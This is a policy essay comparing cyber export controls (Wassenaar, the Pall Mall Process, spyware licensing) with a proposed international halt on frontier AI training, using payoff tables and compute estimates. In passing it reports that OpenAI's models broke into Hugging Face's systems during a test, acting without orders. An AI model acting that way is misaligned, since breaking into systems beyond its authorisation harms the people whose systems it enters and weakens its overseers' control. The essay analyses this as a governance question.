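On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The draft treats access differently from the American order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install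 a restricted model in a Singapore data centre, although people there could use the same model through a browser.

The draft would not limit training in China, but it could affect developers elsewhere. Many of them adapt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of training their own from scratch. If China withheld its new models, it would deny those developers an input, as the United States does by restricting chip exports.

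The draft would reduce this effect by exempting technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and by simplifying licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Still, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

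Neither China's draft nor the American order limits what the government imposing it can develop for itself. The chip controls do not either, and neither did the encryption controls, which never prevented the NSA from using strong encryption while companies sold a weak version to the public.

### What spyware makers need

Spyware makers can work on ordinary computers and do not depend on anything as easy to withhold as advanced chips. Their scarcest inputs are skilled programmers and knowledge of flaws that phone and software companies have not yet fixed. A researcher can discover such a flaw alone, and it has no serial number for an inspector to check.

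Governments try to keep the know-how for developing intrusion software from foreign spyware makers by requiring a licence to export it. But published information is exempt, and a company can hire people who already have the skills. In November 2021 the United States took a different approach and put NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell the company computers, software and other goods. This made business harder for NSO, but other spyware makers could still buy the same products.

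R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". The encryption controls are a counterexample. They held back the use of strong encryption for decades, even though software is easy to copy, because American companies dominated the world market and could not afford to lose foreign sales. No single country dominates the spyware market that way, so if one country refuses a vendor a licence, a competitor elsewhere may be able to supply the customer.

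AI may change what spyware makers depend on. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If spyware makers came to rely on models this capable, a government that controlled access to those models could withhold an important input. But it could do so only until other models caught up. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, was among the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

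## Does agreement on cyber controls show that states would accept a halt?

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including rivals such as the United States and Russia, all agreed to control exports of hacking tools. That agreement is weak support for the optimists' inference that rivals could also agree to stop training more powerful AI models, because governments give up very little under the cyber controls and would give up a great deal under a halt.

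When Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed their Compute Pause Button in 2025, they drew on Wassenaar most directly for one part of the plan, a worldwide system of licences for exporting AI chips. As in Wassenaar, states would agree on a shared list and national agencies would decide on each sale. The plan would add limits on how many chips each buyer could get and inspections of major buyers. For limits on manufacturing chips, they drew instead on American quotas for making controlled drugs and OPEC's quotas for oil.

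Even in this plan, Wassenaar is mainly a precedent for a transfer rule. The authors acknowledge that it has no means of verifying compliance, leaves enforcement to each member and does not include China. They also write that "voluntary measures will not suffice" for frontier AI, because states and companies would have too much to gain by breaking them. Their case that states can govern dangerous technologies together depends more on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have binding rules and inspectors.

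By Bartha's standard for analogies, the cyber controls are evidence that states would accept a halt only if whatever led states to accept the controls could also lead them to accept a halt. The most likely explanation is that the controls required them to give up little.

### Why the cyber agreement was cheap

A government that accepted the cyber controls could go on building, buying and using hacking tools itself. The arrangement's founding document protects its members' right to acquire the means of self-defence. Korzak explains that governments setting export controls have traditionally weighed the profit from selling an item against the security risk of letting it spread. They did not have to weigh losing their own hacking tools, because the controls did not require them to give any up.

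Each government also kept the final say on every licence. States differ in how much evidence they require before refusing a licence, and in how willing they are to refuse one at all (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*). Wassenaar's members recommend considering the risk of human rights abuses before exporting weapons, but they have no equivalent recommendation for dual-use goods, which include the spyware entries. Members could also delay applying controls. The United States took eight years to apply the 2013 controls and stayed in the arrangement throughout.

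Many of the companies that sold surveillance technology were in the European Union, and some of them could expect to lose sales under the controls. But the industry was small, and its sales to repressive governments had already embarrassed its home countries.

At least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU apply one of their dual-use lists, including Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bromley and Brockmann. This is weak evidence that states will support restrictions on dangerous technology when they have no obligation to adopt them. A government that copies the list can still approve any export it likes, so it has little reason not to copy it.

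States would have agreed to the cyber controls whether they were willing to accept burdensome restrictions or only light ones, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would respond to a halt.

### The Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process is a voluntary initiative that France and Britain launched in 2024 to tackle the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. It is a better test than Wassenaar because its texts cover developing and using the tools as well as exporting them. If governments were ready to limit their own hacking abilities, they could have done so there.

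The states that agreed on cyber controls chose not to halt the development of cyber tools. The founding declaration, *The Pall Mall Process* (2024), recognises a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of these tools. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is not legally binding, says governments should ensure that anyone developing, selling or using them does so only for lawful and necessary purposes. Its examples of lawful purposes include national security, defence and the investigation of serious crime. It also says officials should license exports only to a specific user for a defined purpose, but should not use the controls to "impose undue market restrictions to States".

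*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) says the process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves. Twenty-seven states have endorsed its code, including Poland, Hungary and Greece, where the European Parliament had investigated spyware abuse. Israel and India, which both have spyware vendors, were still not taking part in July 2026, and neither was Spain.

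Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process marks a move from denying the use of spyware to an "embrace of use". Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs was more favourable, saying that drafting the code had started new debates inside governments. But she thought governments were unlikely to voluntarily let anyone hold them to account, because many, especially those with smaller militaries and intelligence agencies, consider commercial hacking tools important to their security.

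On November 11, 2026, the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Under the guidelines, a company should stop selling to a customer and supporting its tools when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that representatives of 43 countries attended the conference and 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalties. The French foreign ministry stressed that the guidelines do not question "uses that states consider legitimate" in national security, defence, fighting organised crime or cybersecurity.

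Civil society groups had wanted the guidelines to go further. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said they had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let someone disable a tool remotely, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that governments had no real mechanism for reporting what they had done. Signing the earlier code does not seem to have required much of them either. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, a study by the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles hacking tools.

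### A worked example

Suppose two rival states are considering an agreement. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the difference in what states would give up, and each state's payoff is zero if there is no agreement.

If each state loses 1 in sales under an export rule and gains 3 because the other stops selling hacking tools to its enemies, both are better off by 2. If each state loses 5 under a halt because it gives up more capable AI, and gains 4 because its rival does too, both are worse off by 1. They would then reject the halt even if inspectors could guarantee that nobody would cheat.

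Now suppose each state also expects to lose 3 from accidents with its own AI if it keeps training. A halt would spare it that loss, so each state's result from a halt rises from −1 to +2.

| Agreement | Both comply | A state complies and its rival cheats | A state cheats and its rival complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Halt, no accident risk | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Halt, accident loss of 3 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

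With the accident risk included, the halt is worth as much to each state as the export rule. But if one state halted while its rival secretly kept training, the state that halted would get −2 and the rival would get +4, more than the +2 it would get by complying. Each state would therefore be tempted to cheat and would have reason to suspect the other of cheating.

Good enough inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* before it gains anything, and the agreement then collapses, returning both states to a payoff of zero. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average. Complying is worth 2, so complying is better if *p* is more than one half.

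If the accident loss is below 1, the states don't want a halt. If it is above 5, each would stop training even if its rival continued, so they would not need a treaty. Between 1 and 5, both want a halt, but only if they can trust each other to comply.

The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one expects an accident loss of 3 and the other expects none, the halt is worth +2 to the first and −1 to the second. The worried state could still persuade its rival to halt by offering it something worth between 1 and 2. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence contains such incentives, including access to AI infrastructure for countries that join.

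The export rule also tempts states to cheat, since +3 is better than +2. Wassenaar's members can tolerate that temptation without inspectors partly because a state that complies while others cheat loses only some sales.

### When a state's own AI endangers it

Optimists could use this example to reply that governments kept their own spyware because it seldom threatened them, but might accept limits on their own AI if they believed it did. States could then have a reason to agree to a halt even if it meant giving up a lot, and the history of the cyber controls would be weak evidence that they would refuse.

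Finke supports this reply with the history of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told the UN General Assembly in 1961 that mankind must end war or war would end mankind. He also reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that this kind of fear led states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, although no international body had ever gained so much control by voluntary agreement.

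But the nuclear powers themselves accepted much less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests is a closer parallel, because atmospheric tests dropped radioactive fallout on the testing countries' own people. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, which removed most of that danger and kept the military benefit.

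Governments facing a dangerous AI model would probably look for a similar alternative to a halt. They might, for example, train it in isolated data centres or let only a few trusted agencies use it. A halt would appeal to them only if they concluded that such measures would not work.

Finke assumes that governments negotiating a halt would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. In support, he cites a statement comparing the two dangers, signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China. But governments may not share the fears of their researchers and company heads. Finke adds that states willing to negotiate probably would share them, which is plausible but leaves open whether the leading states would be willing to negotiate.

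He also assumes, pessimistically, that the parties could not switch off each other's AI chips. A great power would then comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. In the example, that damage would have to exceed 2 to outweigh the gain from cheating, and it would occur only if someone found out.

### Fear and appetite under a cyber trigger

The optimists' reply is hard to defend when the trigger for a halt is a model's ability to attack computer networks unaided, because military and intelligence agencies want that ability. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the June export order interrupted its access. A model that triggered the halt would be more useful to such an agency than any earlier one, so governments would have to stop when continuing looked most valuable.

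In the example, suppose the trigger raises the value of what each state gives up from 5 to 7, and the value of its rival's restraint from 4 to 5. If the accident loss stays at 3, a halt is worth only +1 to each state, while cheating is worth +5. Inspectors would then have to catch more than four in five cheats, up from one in two.

Governments have kept their hacking tools even after seeing them cause harm. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, using an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost control of. The United States kept making such tools. The Pall Mall code reflects the same attitude. Under the code, governments should have a process for deciding what to do about the software flaws they discover, and should encourage everyone who handles hacking tools to protect them against leaks.

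An AI model can be dangerous in a way a stolen exploit is not, because it may act without orders. OpenAI's models did so in the summer of 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A general might want a model that can break into an enemy's network, but not if it might also break into his own. If the accident loss rose from 3 to 6 along with the ability, a halt would be worth +4 to each state, and inspectors would need to catch just over one cheat in five.

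A cyber trigger therefore makes agreement easier if it increases governments' fear of the model more than their desire for it, and harder if it does the opposite. Their confidence in containment matters too. If they believed that isolating the model would reduce the accident loss to 1, the halt would again be worth −1 to each of them, and they would prefer to keep training under stronger isolation. OpenAI made a similar choice when it tightened the restrictions on Astra and then released it.

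Biological weapons are an easier subject for agreement than cyber tools. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Nearly every state has already renounced those weapons, so a government would give up little by signing such a ban. Few governments that can attack computer networks have offered to renounce that ability.

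### Signs from late 2026

Concern about losing control of AI grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A slowdown could cost their employers money, so their support is stronger evidence than support from outsiders. But they asked for the means to control the pace of development, and a government could pay for the tools without ever agreeing to use them on its own developers.

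The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, warning that its development could outpace the ability to control it. Binding measures would go further than anything in the Pall Mall Process. But under a limit on the largest training runs, a country without a frontier developer would give up much less than the United States or China, like a state in the example that gives up 1 instead of 5.

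The American government preferred voluntary commitments from its own companies. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, not just machines that surpass humans. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could eventually help check compliance with a halt, but these commitments do not limit how large a model the companies may train or restrict the government's own use of AI.

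France brought governments and companies together in Paris on November 9 to agree on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to having mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". A company with such a mechanism could obey an order to halt. But the declaration does not specify what level of danger would require a shutdown, or give anyone outside the company the power to order one.

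The Dutch government lists nine states that signed the declaration: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The two countries with the strongest AI developers were therefore missing from a declaration that would not have required them to stop anything.

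Two days later the United States endorsed the Pall Mall guidelines on hacking tools. Within one week, it had accepted voluntary rules for an industry whose products governments may keep using, but had not joined a voluntary declaration on frontier AI. This is consistent with governments accepting international rules more readily when their own capabilities are not at stake, though the United States may have had other reasons for treating the two texts differently, including a preference for its own accord with the companies.

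On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can bring governments together but has no power to bind them, and a framework for managing risks need not limit training. If the US or Chinese government offered to open its own data centres to inspectors provided the other did the same, that would be much stronger evidence that a halt is possible, because that government would be offering to bear some of the burden itself.

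## Do the weak results of cyber controls count against a halt?

The weak results of the cyber controls are poor evidence that a training halt would fail. The controls were never meant to reduce the number of hacking tools companies made, and licensing records cannot show whether that number fell, so the failure to control sales doesn't support pessimists' claim that states cannot control the creation of AI. Training a frontier model is also much harder to hide than writing an exploit, though this advantage may last only a few years because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

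### The pessimists' evidence

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares attempts to keep American AI models from Chinese companies with attempts to control spyware. Spyware vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to get round restrictions at home, and AI customers have avoided restrictions in similar ways. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil Claude models.

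In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly against denying technology to rivals. They argue that three years of tightening chip restrictions did not open a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The day after the June order on Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run.

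The Atlantic Council says it is not arguing for abandoning export controls, and Graylin and Rosenwasser want governments to regulate AI at home. A pessimist who uses their evidence against a halt also has to claim that the cyber controls failed at what they attempted and that a halt would be harder in every respect that matters, and both claims are doubtful.

### What the licensing records show

Bromley and Maletta collected the European Union's figures on exports of systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software. From 2015 to 2021, member states granted 7 to 25 licences a year, 90 in all. For 2022, the EU instead published the number of applications, which was 20.

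Refusals for these systems are available separately only for 2017, when officials granted 16 licences and refused 13, about 45 per cent of the total. In the same year they granted 168 licences for equipment that intercepts mobile phones and refused 20, about 11 per cent. One year's figures can't establish a pattern, but they show that officials did not approve everything.

Other parts of the record are weaker. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta had found no reports that any member state had used the EU's catch-all clause to demand a licence, or that any company had reported a suspicious sale under it. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied figures on surveillance exports for 2022. The published figures also don't show what the licences covered. Some may have been for tools that companies use to test their own defences, and a licence for a spyware system that can watch thousands of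 people counts the same as one for a small test kit.

Bromley and Maletta also found 43 companies producing spyware in 18 states in August 2025, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. They counted 188 companies making surveillance tools of all kinds, and all but the ten in China were in states that apply the Wassenaar list. Their sources on China and Russia were thinner than those on Europe and North America, so the true share of companies outside the controls may be higher. Still, since the controls cover most of the known makers, the figures suggest that the main weakness is how states apply them. In 2022, for example, the Greek government admitted that it had licensed the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar.

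Despite these gaps, Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced "significant results" against the spread and misuse of surveillance tools. Their best evidence comes from American measures against particular companies, such as the listing of NSO Group and financial sanctions on people and firms connected with Intellexa. They credit ordinary licensing with more modest achievements. It has given states an agreed description of the riskiest tools, a record of who exports them and a legal basis for prosecuting companies that sell without permission.

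### Why the figures cannot show whether companies made fewer tools

Licensing figures count exports that companies asked permission to make. A firm that sells only to its own government doesn't appear in them, and a firm that officials turn down still has its product. If the number of licences fell, companies might have stopped exporting, moved abroad, stopped applying because they expected a refusal, or started selling access through the cloud without seeking a licence.

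Export licence figures can be a poor guide to production. At least 15 companies in the EU appear to make digital forensics tools, which police use to copy data from seized phones and computers. Yet the EU figures for 2021 and 2022 contain only two licences or applications to export them, perhaps because many of the products do not meet the technical thresholds on the control list.

The count of 43 spyware makers also cannot show a trend. To know whether the controls reduced production, researchers would need a comparable count from before 2013 and an estimate of how the industry would have grown without the controls. Demand for spyware may have risen for unrelated reasons, such as the spread of encrypted messaging, which makes ordinary wiretaps less useful.

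The controls restrict only exports, so even a sharp rise in production would not mean that they had failed to do what they were designed to do. The fair criticism is that governments approved sales they should have refused. Those approvals are a good reason to doubt that governments would be willing to enforce rules, including a halt, against their own companies, but they are not evidence that governments tried to stop people from making a technology and failed.

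### From an easier task to a harder one

Failure at an easier task reliably predicts failure at a harder one only if the harder task contains all the obstacles that caused the first failure. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim two, but may be able to run a mile, even if that takes more effort, because running calls for different abilities.

A halt would be politically harder than export controls on cyber tools, because governments would have to give up far more. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would also do more damage. A spyware vendor in a lax state can supply some of the customers that others refuse, but a single outside state that trained much stronger models could defeat the purpose of a halt.

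But some of the obstacles that weakened the cyber controls would largely disappear under a halt. According to the Atlantic Council, the core problem in enforcing controls on both spyware and AI access is knowing who the buyer is and whether to trust them. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit might still have to trace chips through shell companies, but they would not have to judge whether a buyer was trustworthy.

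Officials enforcing a compute limit would also have less to predict than officials licensing spyware. To refuse a spyware licence, officials have to estimate what a foreign police force will do with the software. In many states the exporter can challenge the refusal in court, where the government might need to demonstrate a risk of serious human rights violations. Bromley and Maletta note that this may be difficult because spyware is often less directly connected to the abuse than a weapon is. Under a compute limit, the authorities would have to show that a developer had exceeded the limit. Lawyers could have a narrower dispute about how to count operations.

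The Chinese developers that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe were free to train models while they caught up. Restrictions that slow one side still let it close the gap, whereas a halt would stop both sides. Distillation would also matter less, since it mainly helps a developer catch up with a stronger model that already exists, and under a halt there would be no new stronger models to copy.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also describe how China requires a security assessment and an official filing before a company releases an AI model to the public. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had gone through the process. This shows that a government can make hundreds of AI developers submit to review before releasing a model, though it doesn't show that China could enforce a limit on training.

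### Writing an exploit and training a model

A skilled researcher can write an exploit alone or in a small team, using ordinary computers and a copy of the software under attack. The exploit is a file that the researcher can encrypt and send abroad in seconds. Bromley and Maletta explain that licensing authorities need specialist abilities such as digital forensics to enforce controls on such transfers, and smaller states may not have these abilities.

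Training a frontier model leaves a much larger physical trace. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations and each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $900 million, and they and their cooling would draw 30 to 60 megawatts. The developer would also need a building, a power connection, technicians and a supplier willing to sell that many chips, any of which might reveal the project to inspectors.

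The weak results of cyber controls count considerably less against a halt because frontier training depends on advanced chips, whose supply is a physical chokepoint. A government might still hide a large project, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, but it would have to conceal far more than an exploit writer does.

The advantage disappears once training is over, because a finished model, like an exploit, is a file that a thief could copy and send anywhere. The record of the cyber controls is therefore better evidence about containing existing models than about preventing new ones.

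### How much failure each rule can tolerate

A halt would have to work much more reliably than an export control. Blocking one spyware sale may protect some journalists or dissidents even if other sales go ahead, but a halt meant to prevent a catastrophic AI system might fail completely if one developer evaded it.

An export control that stopped 95 per cent of spyware sales to abusive governments would be a great success. Suppose inspectors enforcing a halt had the same chance of stopping any group that tried to train a forbidden model. If three groups tried, and their chances of success were independent, the inspectors would have about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) of stopping all three. With 20 groups the chance would be about 36 per cent, and with 100 it would be less than 1 per cent.

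A halt is therefore most plausible while only a few organisations can attempt the banned training and the training requires facilities that are hard to hide. Both conditions depend on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

### Anthropic's disclosure of its training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He attributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, and wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

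Outside estimates matter to a halt because researchers have used them to judge how large a dangerous project would have to be. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the disclosure showed that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which is still ten times the upper limit in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence.

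The disclosure quickly worried people who study international agreements on AI. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption could fail sooner if developers need smaller clusters than expected. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that much depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

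A developer that already has a model may also be able to skip much of the work. Developers first pretrain frontier models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for good results on practice tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore be easy to get round, and Kaplan warns that it would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

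### How quickly the advantage could shrink

According to Epoch AI, researchers estimate the gain from better algorithms by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with data on training compute. They then work out statistically how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from using it better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 6²).

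| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

After two years the run would still exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and would need 800 chips, 50 times as many as the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. But those chips would cost only about $25 million, and a government could probably hide them if it could get them without inspectors noticing. After about two years and seven months the run would fall below the limit. The parties could lower the limit, but that would stop more harmless training. After a little over four years, the 16 chips anyone may keep unmonitored would be enough, and a small private group might be able to break the halt unnoticed.

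These dates apply to a result that developers can already achieve. A halt is meant to prevent models more capable than today's, which would take more compute. Each stage in the table would arrive about 15 months later if a dangerous model would need 10²⁷ operations now, and about eight months earlier if it would need only 3 × 10²⁵.

At the estimated rate, the physical scale of training might give inspectors a large advantage over a cheating government for two or three years, and over smaller groups for four or five. The rate could rise or fall.

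### Would efficiency keep improving during a halt?

Some evidence suggests progress is getting faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up around April 2024. Greater use of compute contributed to that growth, so efficiency alone may not have improved twice as fast. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI takes over more algorithms research, even if training runs do not grow much. If efficiency research went twice as fast, the periods in the table would be half as long.

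The sixfold figure may also exaggerate what a small hidden project could achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If this pattern is common, a group with a few dozen chips would benefit less than a large company from the same discoveries, and what the last rows of the table describe would happen later.

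A halt could slow the discoveries themselves, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, where both are inputs to research. If a halt cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 0.1⁰·⁴⁵, or about 35 per cent, of its earlier speed. The yearly gain in efficiency would drop from sixfold to about 1.9-fold, and almost 12 years would pass before 16 chips were enough for today's 10²⁶ result.

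In the same model, a tenfold increase in research labour would more than cancel the cut in compute. AI agents could supply much of that labour, because most plans for a halt would let people keep using existing models. A halt that lasted many years would therefore have to restrict both what researchers and their AI agents work on and how many chips they use.

Some supporters of slowing AI down already treat limits on compute as a way to gain time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of their compute use and shift most of their compute away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on that research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not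 be enough to prevent disaster, and they would use it to set up a more durable system.

Under the 2025 draft agreement, a halt might last for decades, and counting chips would probably stop being enough on its own long before it ended. Enforcement would depend more and more on keeping researchers from developing and sharing better algorithms. Inspectors would then face much the same problem as licensing officials have with exploits, because a small team can discover an algorithm and email it abroad.

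## What can the cyber controls teach the designers of a halt?

The cyber controls are more useful as a guide to drafting a halt than as evidence about whether states would accept one. An unclear definition or missing data can spoil any technical rule, so designers of a halt can learn from the cyber controls to consult practitioners before settling on a definition and to collect comparable reports from every country. They can't copy the exemptions for defensive work, because a single training run can produce a model that is good at both repairing and attacking software.

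Many of these lessons come from the United States, which wrote the 2013 entries into national law only after a failed draft and a second round of international negotiations.

### The American draft of 2015

The US government usually takes about six months to put a change to the Wassenaar list into its regulations, according to *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (Maurer, 2016), testimony to a US commission that monitors human rights. The entries on hacking tools took nearly three times as long because government agencies spent months discussing how to apply them. In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule and invited comments for two months, instead of issuing a final rule as it normally would.

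The draft, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, would have required a licence to export the listed tools and know-how to any country except Canada. Officials would have looked favourably on some applications, such as those to supply the British or Australian government. By default, they would have refused applications for any product that included or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer). Applicants might also have had to hand over parts of their source code.

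The draft explicitly covered penetration testing products, which security companies use to attack a client's network with the client's permission. If a bank in Frankfurt had hired an American company to look for weaknesses in its network, the company would have needed a licence to send its testing software there. Officials would probably have refused the licence if the software could use zero-day exploits. The requirement would have hindered the company but not criminals planning to attack the same bank, because they would not have applied for a licence.

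Unpublished research on software flaws and how to exploit them also counted as controlled technology. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to tell the company privately how an attacker could exploit it, though she could have published the same explanation without one.

The department received almost 300 comments. Google, Cisco and Symantec objected, and even some of the civil society groups that had campaigned for export controls worried about the effect on security research. Many commenters thought the entries covered far more than governments had intended and would require licences for much legitimate work. Officials replied that they did not intend to limit security research. According to Maurer, researchers were not reassured because prosecutors had already stretched the wording of an American anti-hacking law to seek harsh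 sentences.

Part of the problem was the Wassenaar text itself. Seven months before the draft, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition of intrusion software described techniques programmers use everywhere. One example was Detours, a Microsoft library that lets companies patch security flaws by intercepting a running program and changing what it does next.

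That reading is debatable, because the definition also requires intrusion software to be designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and Detours isn't obviously designed for either. But a company deciding whether to apply for a licence has to guess how an official will read the definition, and it may face heavy penalties if it guesses wrong.

### Renegotiation and the 2021 rule

The government announced later in 2015 that it would not adopt the draft. Part of the problem was the wording of an international list, so the government asked the other members to change it. On March 1, 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States had proposed deleting the entry on know-how for developing intrusion software. Most members had already written that entry into their own rules, and on March 3 Maurer told the commission that major revisions were not feasible.

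The members kept the entry, but after negotiations in 2016 and 2017 they agreed on three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes:

- The original entries covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it. Members replaced these phrases with "command and control", which better describes how an attacker directs an implant.
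- They exempted know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack).
- They exempted software that only provides basic updates and upgrades.

Bromley and Maletta point out that these changes did not explicitly exempt penetration testing tools or exploits, and that some governments appear to use the controls to regulate advanced versions of both.

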